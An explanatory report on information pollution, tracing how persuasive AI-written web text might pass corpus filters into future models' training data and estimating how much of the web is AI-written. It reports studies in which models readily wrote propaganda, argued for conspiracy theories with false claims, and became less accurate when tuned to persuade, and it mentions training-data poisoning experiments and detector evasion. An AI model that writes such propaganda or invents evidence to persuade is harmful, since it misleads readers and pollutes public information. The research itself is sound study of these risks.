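# Persuasive AI-Generated Content, Information Pollution and the Training Data of Future AI Systems

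## What information pollution is and how web text becomes training data

Information pollution is content that, intentionally or not, makes accurate information harder to find, recognise or trust. The term is older than today's chatbots, but it matters to artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind those chatbots, learn from text that developers collect from the public web and now also write some of that text. A false page can mislead its readers, and a model later trained on it may repeat its errors.

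Official definitions are narrower. *Information Integrity* (Hanafin, 2022), a guidance paper for the United Nations Development Programme, limits the term to verifiably false, misleading or manipulated content that could cause harm, and sorts it partly by motive. Disinformation is false and deliberately harmful, misinformation is false without that intent, and mal-information twists real facts to hurt someone. A later United Nations brief, *From Principles to Practice* (2025), defines the term as an "oversupply of misleading or false information", which usefully includes quantity. For a corpus (the body of text on which a developer trains a model), the content of the text matters more than the writer's motive, because training software handles a lie and an honest mistake identically.

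Polluting text can be false, slanted, or merely empty or repetitive. Slanted text can mislead without containing a false sentence. A site that reports every accident at nuclear plants and none at coal plants would pass a fact-check of each article but still give its readers a distorted picture. As an example of repetitive text, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CuraWeb* how they built a training corpus at the Chinese company Meituan and found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages made from one template, such as salary calculators with a separate page for each state. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in one web archive. A list of months doesn't give readers false beliefs, but Hanafin points out that an abundance of low-quality text makes reliable information harder to find and to trust.

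### From a web page to a model's answer

Suppose a small cycling site publishes a fluent, 700-word chatbot-written article claiming that a night in the freezer restores a bicycle helmet after a crash. The claim is false, because foam crushed in a crash stays crushed. The article is invented, but the steps by which it could become training data are real, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them unusually well. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code along with the models, while most large developers disclose far less.

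**Crawl.** A program follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) lists three prominent corpora derived from it, Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so a page in the archive can reach many developers. The helmet article drops out at this stage if the crawler never finds a link to it, if the site's owner blocks crawlers, or if the article appears too late. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 snapshots of the archive and stopped at the end of 2024, while the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) was trained on pages up to October 2025.

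**Text extraction.** A stored page is mostly code, menus and advertisements. Extraction software removes these and keeps the main text. If the freezer claim had appeared only in a picture, the software would have dropped it.

**Rules of thumb.** Next, developers apply crude tests that take little compute to run on billions of documents. Olmo 3's developers removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, pages with stock spam phrases, and pages without English text. Together these tests cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The helmet article passes them all unless its site is on the blocklist. Developers also choose how strict to make the tests. Li and colleagues loosened the usual rules, which were discarding mathematics and science, and kept 87% of their documents where the standard settings would have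 kept about a third.

**Removal of duplicates.** Crawlers revisit pages and websites copy one another, so developers use software to delete exact copies, then near-copies that share most of their word sequences, then long passages that recur in otherwise different pages. For Olmo 3, this cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Developers remove duplicates partly because, as *MobileLLM-R2* notes, repeated text increases memorisation. If fifty sites reprint the helmet article, roughly one copy remains, but a search for shared word sequences can miss fifty versions reworded by a chatbot. Li and colleagues therefore added a step that compares documents by meaning, which removed a further 19% of what remained after word matching. From each group of near-copies, the Olmo 3 procedure keeps the one with the latest crawl date, so an accurate page could in principle be replaced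 by a later copy with one figure altered.

**Quality filtering.** The remaining text still ranges from textbook chapters to gibberish, so developers train a small classifier to score it. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), most state-of-the-art models depend on such filters, which work largely by removing bad text. The helmet article probably passes, because "bad" mostly means badly written. Li and colleagues found that their model-based filter rejected text mainly for garbled characters, sentence fragments and other faults of form, rather than for factual errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite web pages in the style of an encyclopedia while preserving the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, and some pages that would have failed now passed.

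Three of the four collections used as examples of good text to train the Olmo 3 classifier consist largely of chatbot output. Such a filter may even favor a clean chatbot article, though this is a guess based on the training data, not a measured result. Some developers do include accuracy in their filtering criteria. *Gaperon* (2025), on a suite of English and French models, describes a classifier trained on labels from a model that was prompted to consider accuracy among other criteria. This should help against well-known errors, but it would help less with the helmet claim, because a labelling model that was trained on nothing about the subject has little to check the claim against.

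The developer next decides how much of each kind of text to use, a step called mixing. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured which did best on test questions, and used the results to raise the share of science, mathematics and software. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. Within each topic, the procedure favoured highly rated text and could repeat the best of it up to seven times. Mixing can therefore drop the helmet article or repeat it. About 3.15 billion web documents reached this stage, roughly one in eighty of those in the original crawl. An English article's chances were better than that, because so many of the documents removed were copies or pages in other languages.

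**Pretraining.** This is the first stage at which the text changes a model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, 32 billion of them in the bigger Olmo 3. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training software then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for truth, so if the page has "freezer" in that position, training treats "freezer" as the correct prediction even if the statement is false.

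However, the article is perhaps 900 tokens in a training mix of 5.9 trillion, or one part in six and a half billion, and every accurate page about helmets counteracts it. It could pass all the filters and still have no detectable effect on the model.

**Later training.** Olmo 3 then went through a shorter round of training on 100 billion selected tokens. More than half were synthetic data (text written by a model), which the developers had generated deliberately. The helmet article is used again only if it belongs to the small, highly rated portion of web text that developers reuse in this round. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good ones. It may teach the model to correct a doubtful claim or decline to repeat it, without erasing what the model learned in pretraining. For the claim to reach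 a reader, someone still has to ask the model about frozen helmets.

### Where the worry came from

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, wrote about persuasive AI before they wrote about polluted training data. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that could find the most convincing argument for any conclusion its user chose. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, with a net deterioration in how societies form their beliefs, "but not a massive one".

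In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes observed that language models were already good at sounding plausible and wise, and that advertising copy was among their leading uses. Propaganda also seemed well suited to automation, and she cited estimates that Chinese party workers were writing about 500 million social media posts for pay. Even so, she put the threat at "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. That ratio treats persuasion as a separate problem. In a note, Barnes added that it might also be reasonable to say that a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society. She also cautioned that fears of epistemic decline, a worsening of people's collective ability to tell what is true, tend to be overblown. Her impression was that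 most earlier alarms had been wrong, so she asked for a higher burden of evidence.

That standard also suits the newer worry that persuasive text will shape later models through their training data. Barnes and Kokotajlo were concerned with what machines do to people's beliefs. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) extends the concern to the models, which may take in more text from troll farms (organisations that post deceptive content for pay) than any human reader, who would tire of the repetition. The operators can also use models to write more of it. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the concern in *Puppets or partners?*. They study campaigns in which real people post political messages that an AI system has composed for them, and argue that enough of this text will enter web corpora to bias the models that developers train next. They support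 this step with experiments in which researchers planted harmful text in training data. Those experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from planted text, but weaker evidence that enough of a campaign's posts would get through a crawl and filters, which Kunst and colleagues infer rather than observe.

### Six claims, and two distinctions

Written out in full, the hypothesis is a chain:

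1. Persuasive AI text costs almost nothing to produce.
2. People publish it in bulk on the open web.
3. It degrades public information, so that readers find less that is accurate or trust it less.
4. It survives the filters that developers apply to web text.
5. Models learn its content, and not just its style.
6. Their output carries that content back to the web, where the cycle repeats.

Each of the six claims can fail on its own. AI-generated text might go mostly into private messages and closed social networks, where crawlers can't reach it. Readers might ignore it. A model might pick up the style of propaganda but none of its assertions. Some of the claims also don't depend on others. An article that no human ever opens can still end up in a corpus, so the fourth and fifth claims could hold even if the third were false. If all six had to hold, and each were 80% likely and independent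 of the others, the whole cycle would have about a one in four chance. Those numbers are made up, but they show that the cycle can be unlikely even when each claim is plausible.

There is also a mathematical objection to the last claim. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses models that train repeatedly on a mixture of original and AI-written material, and concludes that they can keep improving as long as they continue to receive enough good original content. It also acknowledges that the way one model's output actually becomes the next model's training data is much more complicated than its equations.

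That result bears more on model collapse than on the learning of falsehoods. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. It could happen even if every sentence in the first corpus were true, as rare facts and unusual wording became scarcer. A model can learn a falsehood even from a varied corpus. If that corpus contains the helmet article, adding more human writing would protect its variety but not remove the error.

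Training also differs from live search, in which a chatbot fetches web pages while it answers. A page can mislead a chatbot through live search as soon as a search engine lists it, without passing through any of the steps above. In tests on 12 models, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) found that a single polluted page at the top of the results could lead a chatbot to recommend a product that does not exist. Once the page is taken down and the search engine has caught up, the chatbot can no longer draw on it. A claim learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains it. A chatbot that recommends the freezer may have learned the advice in training or just looked it up, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

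## Why persuasive AI text is cheap and often inaccurate

The argument starts with the claim that persuasive AI text costs almost nothing to produce, which anyone can check against developers' per-token prices. In late September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models, at $0.50 per million tokens of output. Suppose a publisher orders 3.6 million articles of 1,100 tokens each, or roughly 800 words. This hypothetical order is close in size to estimates of a year's output from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites covered in a later section. Its 3.96 billion tokens would cost $1,980 at Luna's price, or about $4,000 at a round price of $1 per million. Giving the model a 1,000-token news story to rewrite for each article would add $360.

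The choice of model affects the cost more than the length of the articles does. The same order would cost $5,940 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at the prices Google Cloud listed in November 2026, and $198,000 with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive general model on OpenAI's September list. These sums exclude web hosting, staff and the tokens that some models use for reasoning before they write. Prices at the low end keep falling. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before that cut the order would have cost about $24,000, twelve times its cost with Luna's successor two months later.

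People produce text far more slowly than AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm with 400 staff, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At that rate, 3.6 million items would take 69 years. The comparison is rough because the staff also made memes and ran fake personas, which an article generator doesn't do.

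Cheap AI text is useful to propagandists only if models will write propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models from 2024 and early 2025 for propaganda articles on a thousand theses taken from news stories. Their classifier, which agreed closely with human experts, labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. A standing instruction not to write propaganda made almost no difference. Further training against writing propaganda reduced the behaviour, but a publisher can choose a model without that training.

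### Who publishes it, and why

Some publishers want advertising revenue, which they earn each time someone opens a page. At Luna's price, a 1,100-token article costs about a twentieth of a cent. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views (again an illustrative figure), one view covers the cost of writing nine articles. The publisher can recover its writing costs even if most of its articles go unread, and has little reason to pay for a fact-check that would cost thousands of times more than the article.

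Marketers want a product to appear when someone searches for it or asks a chatbot about it. They can profit even from a page that few people visit, because one well-placed page can be enough to change a chatbot's recommendation, as the tests on polluted search results showed. A marketer's text may be accurate, but it will favour the client.

DC Weekly, a Russian site that posed as an American news outlet, gives an unusually clear view of what a language model added to an influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that until September 2023 the site's operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from a partisan American site and Russian state media. Around 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the stories. The researchers could date the change because some articles went online with the model's notes still attached, including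 one about the article's cynical tone towards the US government.

Afterwards the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. The two sets were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. The study has no comparison site, and the researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

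Copying was already nearly free, so cheaper writing cannot fully explain the extra output. The model also let the operators add the slant they wanted to stories from sources that lacked it. It reworded each story too, which would help the articles survive the removal of duplicates from a corpus.

### What makes it persuasive

AI-written propaganda was nearly as persuasive as human-written propaganda even before ChatGPT was released. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns with articles that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote on the same subjects. In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of those who had read nothing about an article's main claim agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. After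 a person discarded the two of GPT-3's eighteen articles that did not support the intended claim, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

That experiment left open what makes AI text persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of that question. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. They also used a model with web access to check 466,769 factual claims that the persuading models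 had made. Its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers well (a correlation of 0.84).

The average condition moved people by 9.4 points. The study's headline gains were up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting (changing the instructions given to the model). The 51% is for models post-trained specifically to persuade, according to *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, a summary from the London School of Economics. The 27% is the gain from replacing a plain instruction to be persuasive, which moved people by 8.3 points, with an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved them by 10.6.

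| What changed | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Rose with size when post-training was the same |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | Rose by 4.9 points |
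| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Tailoring to the individual | +0.4 | Not reported |

None of the three methods of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point, although many people had feared that a chatbot which knew a voter's age, party and opinions would find the argument that suited them. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion also worked less well than hoped. Recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to persuade.

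The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. For the eight prompting strategies alone, the correlation was 0.77, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99. Other experiments also support the link. When a team led by Lin stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

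### Why the facts run out

The models in the *Science* study were fairly accurate overall. The checker rated 81% of their claims as more true than false. But most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that a model pushed for more and more facts starts with accurate ones and eventually runs out of them.

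The figures for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fit this pattern. When told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and ten, true claims rose from about eight to about 15.5 and false claims from about two to about 9.5, so only about half of the additional claims were true.

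Persuasive AI text is often inaccurate partly because of how language models work. Any political position has a limited number of true, relevant facts in its favour, and a model has learned only some of them reliably. It produces the best-known ones first because they appear most often in its training text. After that, the most probable continuation of a list of statistics is another statistic, whether or not a real one exists. Post-training can teach a model to stop when it is uncertain, but selecting replies for persuasiveness encourages it to continue, because a listener in mid-conversation usually can't tell a real figure from an invented one.

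On this account, the false claims are a by-product of the number of claims made. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims themselves persuade, since a model that is free to invent evidence could make it more convincing. They told one large model to use made-up information, and it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across the study, false claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

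Making AI more persuasive can still produce many inaccurate claims as a by-product. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, post-training and personalisation would raise the persuasive effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%. This would mean about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

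The newest models in the experiments date from early 2025. Later models may know more true facts and so take longer to run out of them. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, but this advantage did not extend to the commercial models. In one experiment, the checker rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same as for a far smaller open model.

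### When the conclusion itself is false

Conspiracy theories have far fewer true facts on their side than most political positions do, so they make a harder test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first three of the four experiments, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

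In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference was within chance, so the true side had no clear advantage on average. But 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place gave similar averages. The next table shows what happened when models argued for the theory. It counts a claim as false if the checker scored it below 40 out of 100, a stricter test than in the *Science* study.

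| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief, in points | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded more people than Gemini 3 Pro did, even though the share of its claims that were false was less than half as large. This again suggests that falsehood itself isn't what persuades people. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so a developer can build a capable model that resists this use, although three of the four developers had not.

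Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by roughly two-thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model stopped arguing its assigned side and often ended up arguing the opposite one. Even when it kept to its assigned side, it retained only 64% of the standard model's effect. If persuasion depends on the number of supporting claims, this result can be reconciled with the finding that false claims add no persuasive power. A model can find plenty of true claims on an ordinary political issue, but it has to invent some to support a false conspiracy theory.

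Some of the effect remained with the accurate version of GPT-4o, which misled people by choosing true but suggestive statements and leaving out their context. Like other slanted text, an article written this way would mostly pass a fact-check.

### From conversation to web page

These experiments on accuracy used conversation, whereas a web page is static text. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two forms. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversation with the same models added 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively, so a short static text achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute discussion. A page also loses little by being the same for every reader, because personalisation had only a weak effect.

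The loss of accuracy is less certain to carry over from conversations to articles. The researchers checked claims from conversations, where a doubtful participant can keep asking for more evidence, whereas the author of a single short article could stop after the five best facts. But a model can run out of facts even when nobody is questioning it, if it has to make many claims. This could happen in an 800-word article packed with evidence, or across a thousand differently worded articles supporting one conclusion. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to find new supporting facts for each article or make them up. This is an inference from the conversation results, and an experiment on batches of articles could test it.

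DC Weekly's operators took another route by giving the model real news stories to rewrite. The model did not have to recall facts, and the rewritten articles kept the facts and quotations of the originals. The pollution in such articles is mainly slant. Cheap text is therefore not always full of errors, and the share of false claims in a chatbot's arguments is a poor estimate of the share on the web.

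### Whether anyone reads it

The main objection to this argument is that the bottleneck has always been people's limited time for reading, which more articles don't increase, rather than the production of text. In every experiment above, researchers recruited people and put the text in front of them. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Long, fact-filled conversations are the most persuasive, and it is unclear whether many people would choose to have them.

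Past influence campaigns support the objection. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still debate whether it had any concrete effect. DC Weekly published 22,889 articles in the eight months that Wack and colleagues examined, but its known successes were about a dozen carefully invented stories. One, which members of the US Congress repeated, claimed that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. The thousands of other articles probably served to make the site look real.

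Readers who change their minds may also not share their new belief. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the proportion rose by at most nine points, which could have been due to chance, and with GPT-5.2 it fell. The posts were only a writing exercise, but the results suggest that false beliefs people get from a chatbot spread less readily than corrections do.

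The objection is strong as an argument about human opinion, since cheap text may persuade hardly anyone if hardly anyone sees it. It is much weaker against the later steps of the chain, because an unread page can still enter a corpus. Attention matters there only indirectly. Crawlers find pages through links, and an unread article attracts few of them, although a publisher with a hundred sites can link them to one another.

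## How much of the web is written by AI

AI-written text now makes up a large part of the web archives that developers use to build corpora. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the text pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with about 2% at the end of 2021. Other recent studies give 10%, 35% and 50%, but these figures mostly measure different things, so they can all be right. They all depend on AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote or heavily edited a text.

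### How a detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is by running a language model over it and recording the probability the model gives each word. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so a predictable text is more likely to be machine-written. Most of the figures below come from another kind of detector, a classifier trained on texts already known to be human-written or machine-written.

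Pangram, a company that sells such a detector, has released a free version called Open Pangram. Its engineers took a small language model and trained it on 60,000 texts. Some were written by people, including news stories, reviews and fiction, some were written by people and edited by a chatbot, and the rest were written entirely by chatbots. Open Pangram scores each new text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI).

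A classifier like this produces scores without explanations, but simpler methods confirm that chatbots have a recognisable style. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) could tell human writing from the output of eight models 92% of the time using just 14 features of each text, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation. The most reliable clues were a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words.

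The user of a detector also has to choose a threshold, the score at which a text counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that a higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of human texts flagged as AI) but raises the false-negative rate (the share of AI texts missed). When they compared four detectors, Pangram's commercial product made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages.

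Detectors do much worse on AI-edited text than on fully AI-written text. In Shan and colleagues' test, Open Pangram caught 99% of the fully AI-written texts but only 76% of the AI-edited ones, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. When a model had changed less than a fifth of the words, 58% of the texts scored below 0.16, the study's cut-off for classing a text as human.

A publisher can also try to avoid detection. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave three leading models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram's commercial detector missed 10% of these imitations overall and 25% of the scientific ones. It had caught all 297 texts that the models wrote from a plain request. Detection rates also fall when new models come out. When Pangram released an update in 2026, it acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from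 the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written.

### One page in ten

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages. They drew 10,000 at random from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. They flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more, a low threshold meant to catch AI editing as well as AI writing. They flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026.

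The share varies widely by type of site. The last column of the table gives Visokay and colleagues' estimates, which cover all languages, leave out very short pages and correct for detector error.

| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Flagged, early 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Estimated, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
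| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies find far more AI text on commercial sites than on university and government ones. The Pew study's .gov figure for early 2026 is based on about five flagged pages out of 669, so small year-to-year changes in it mean little.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the flagged pages include some human writing and leave out some AI writing. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the proportion of them that the detector catches, and q the false-positive rate, then the flagged share f is

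f = s·p + q·(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (f − q) / (s − q).

Pages from before ChatGPT give an estimate of q, the share of human-written pages that a detector wrongly flags as AI-written. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of these pages, and people must have written nearly all of the flagged ones. Pew Research Center's account of its methods supports the interpretation that these flags were errors, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few pages from the same years.

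The detection rate s is harder to estimate. If it is 90%, the true share for July 2026 is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 10.1%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the detector would miss about 100 of the 1,010 AI pages and wrongly flag about 90 human pages, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out. At a detection rate of 70%, which is plausible if many of the pages are human drafts that a chatbot has edited, the true share is about 13%.

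The false-positive rate has to be measured on the same kind of page it is used to correct. A rate of 1% gives an impossible negative share of AI text for the .gov pages. Open Pangram flagged only about 0.3% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT, and using that rate with a 90% detection rate gives an AI share of 0.5%. The correction also assumes that people still write as they did in 2021. If they have picked up habits from chatbots, the false-positive rate may have risen. Visokay and colleagues allow for this by letting the error rates in their statistical model change over time.

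Nobody has a large sample of current web pages whose authorship is known, so the detection rate has to come from test collections. Ordinary web pages seem to be harder to classify. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through both the free and the commercial Pangram detector, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Most pages were plainly human, however, so two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would also agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of 1. The detectors' totals were close because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out, but these figures imply that fewer than half of the pages flagged by either detector were flagged by both. A detector can therefore give a usable count for the web even if its results for single pages are unreliable.

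### Why 10%, 35% and 50% can all be right

The 10% figure covers every page in the archive, including many from before ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages dated after the release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for new websites in mid-2025.

However, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages from the July snapshot. That sample is large enough to keep random error to a few points, but dated pages aren't typical, which is a bigger problem. News stories and blog posts are more likely to have dates than a plumber's home page, for example. If dated pages were typical, the 10% and the 35% would imply that about a quarter of all pages were newer than ChatGPT. The actual share may be higher, with less AI text on the undated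 new pages. Correcting for detector error also matters more here than it did for the whole archive. The correction raises 35% to 38% if the detector catches 90% of AI pages, and to 49% if it catches 70%.

The 50% figure covers only articles. It comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Graphite took 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It included only pages that were marked as articles in their code and that its own classifier identified as articles or lists. It then used three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) to classify each article as mainly AI-generated or not, and averaged the results.

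The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then stayed level for five quarters, at 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects publishers held back because AI articles do badly in search results, but it did not test this.

The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed between 0.1% and 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for the average error rates with the formula above lowers the estimated AI share only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite generated its test articles from plain requests, and such articles are the easiest to detect, so the true share could be higher. An earlier version of the study, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, reported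 that AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. That version used a single detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and its estimates were on average 3.3 points higher than those of the newer version. The newer version, which used three detectors, found about as many AI articles as human ones.

Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between the Pew and Graphite figures to the choice of pages. The Pew sample includes forums, home pages and product lists, where people have less use for a chatbot than when writing articles. Timing adds to the gap because the 35% figure covers everything dated since November 2022, including pages from 2023, when AI text was scarcer, while the 50% figure covers what publishers put out in a single recent quarter.

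The studies also treat mixed authorship differently. A human draft that a chatbot has polished can reach the Pew threshold, while Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote or assisted with most of it. As Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, a writer may use AI for the outline, the first draft or the final edit, so any line between human and AI articles is partly arbitrary. Where the line falls has a limited effect on Graphite's total, because the detectors rarely reported a mixture. GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%.

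### Why the newest estimate is higher

The 24% is harder to reconcile with the 10%, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, with snapshots only a month apart. Visokay and colleagues put the share even higher, at 33%, for pages entirely in English. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, used a second detector on the English pages, and corrected for errors separately by language, type of site and length of text.

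Much of the difference probably comes from short pages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which is 58% of what Common Crawl collected. If all the pages that Bestvater and colleagues flagged were in that 58%, they would make up about 17% of it. Correcting for a detection rate of 70% raises this to 23%. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is about 28%, including pages that combine English with another language. So the gap could be as small as four or five points, although it would be about nine if the detection rate were 90%.

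Differences in how the teams extracted text may explain some of the remaining difference. The Pew sample used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which generally keep menus and footers, and human-written menus could lower an AI-written page's detection score. The larger study may also slightly overestimate the share of AI-written pages. Its figure of about 2% for December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, suggests that some detector error remains after the correction.

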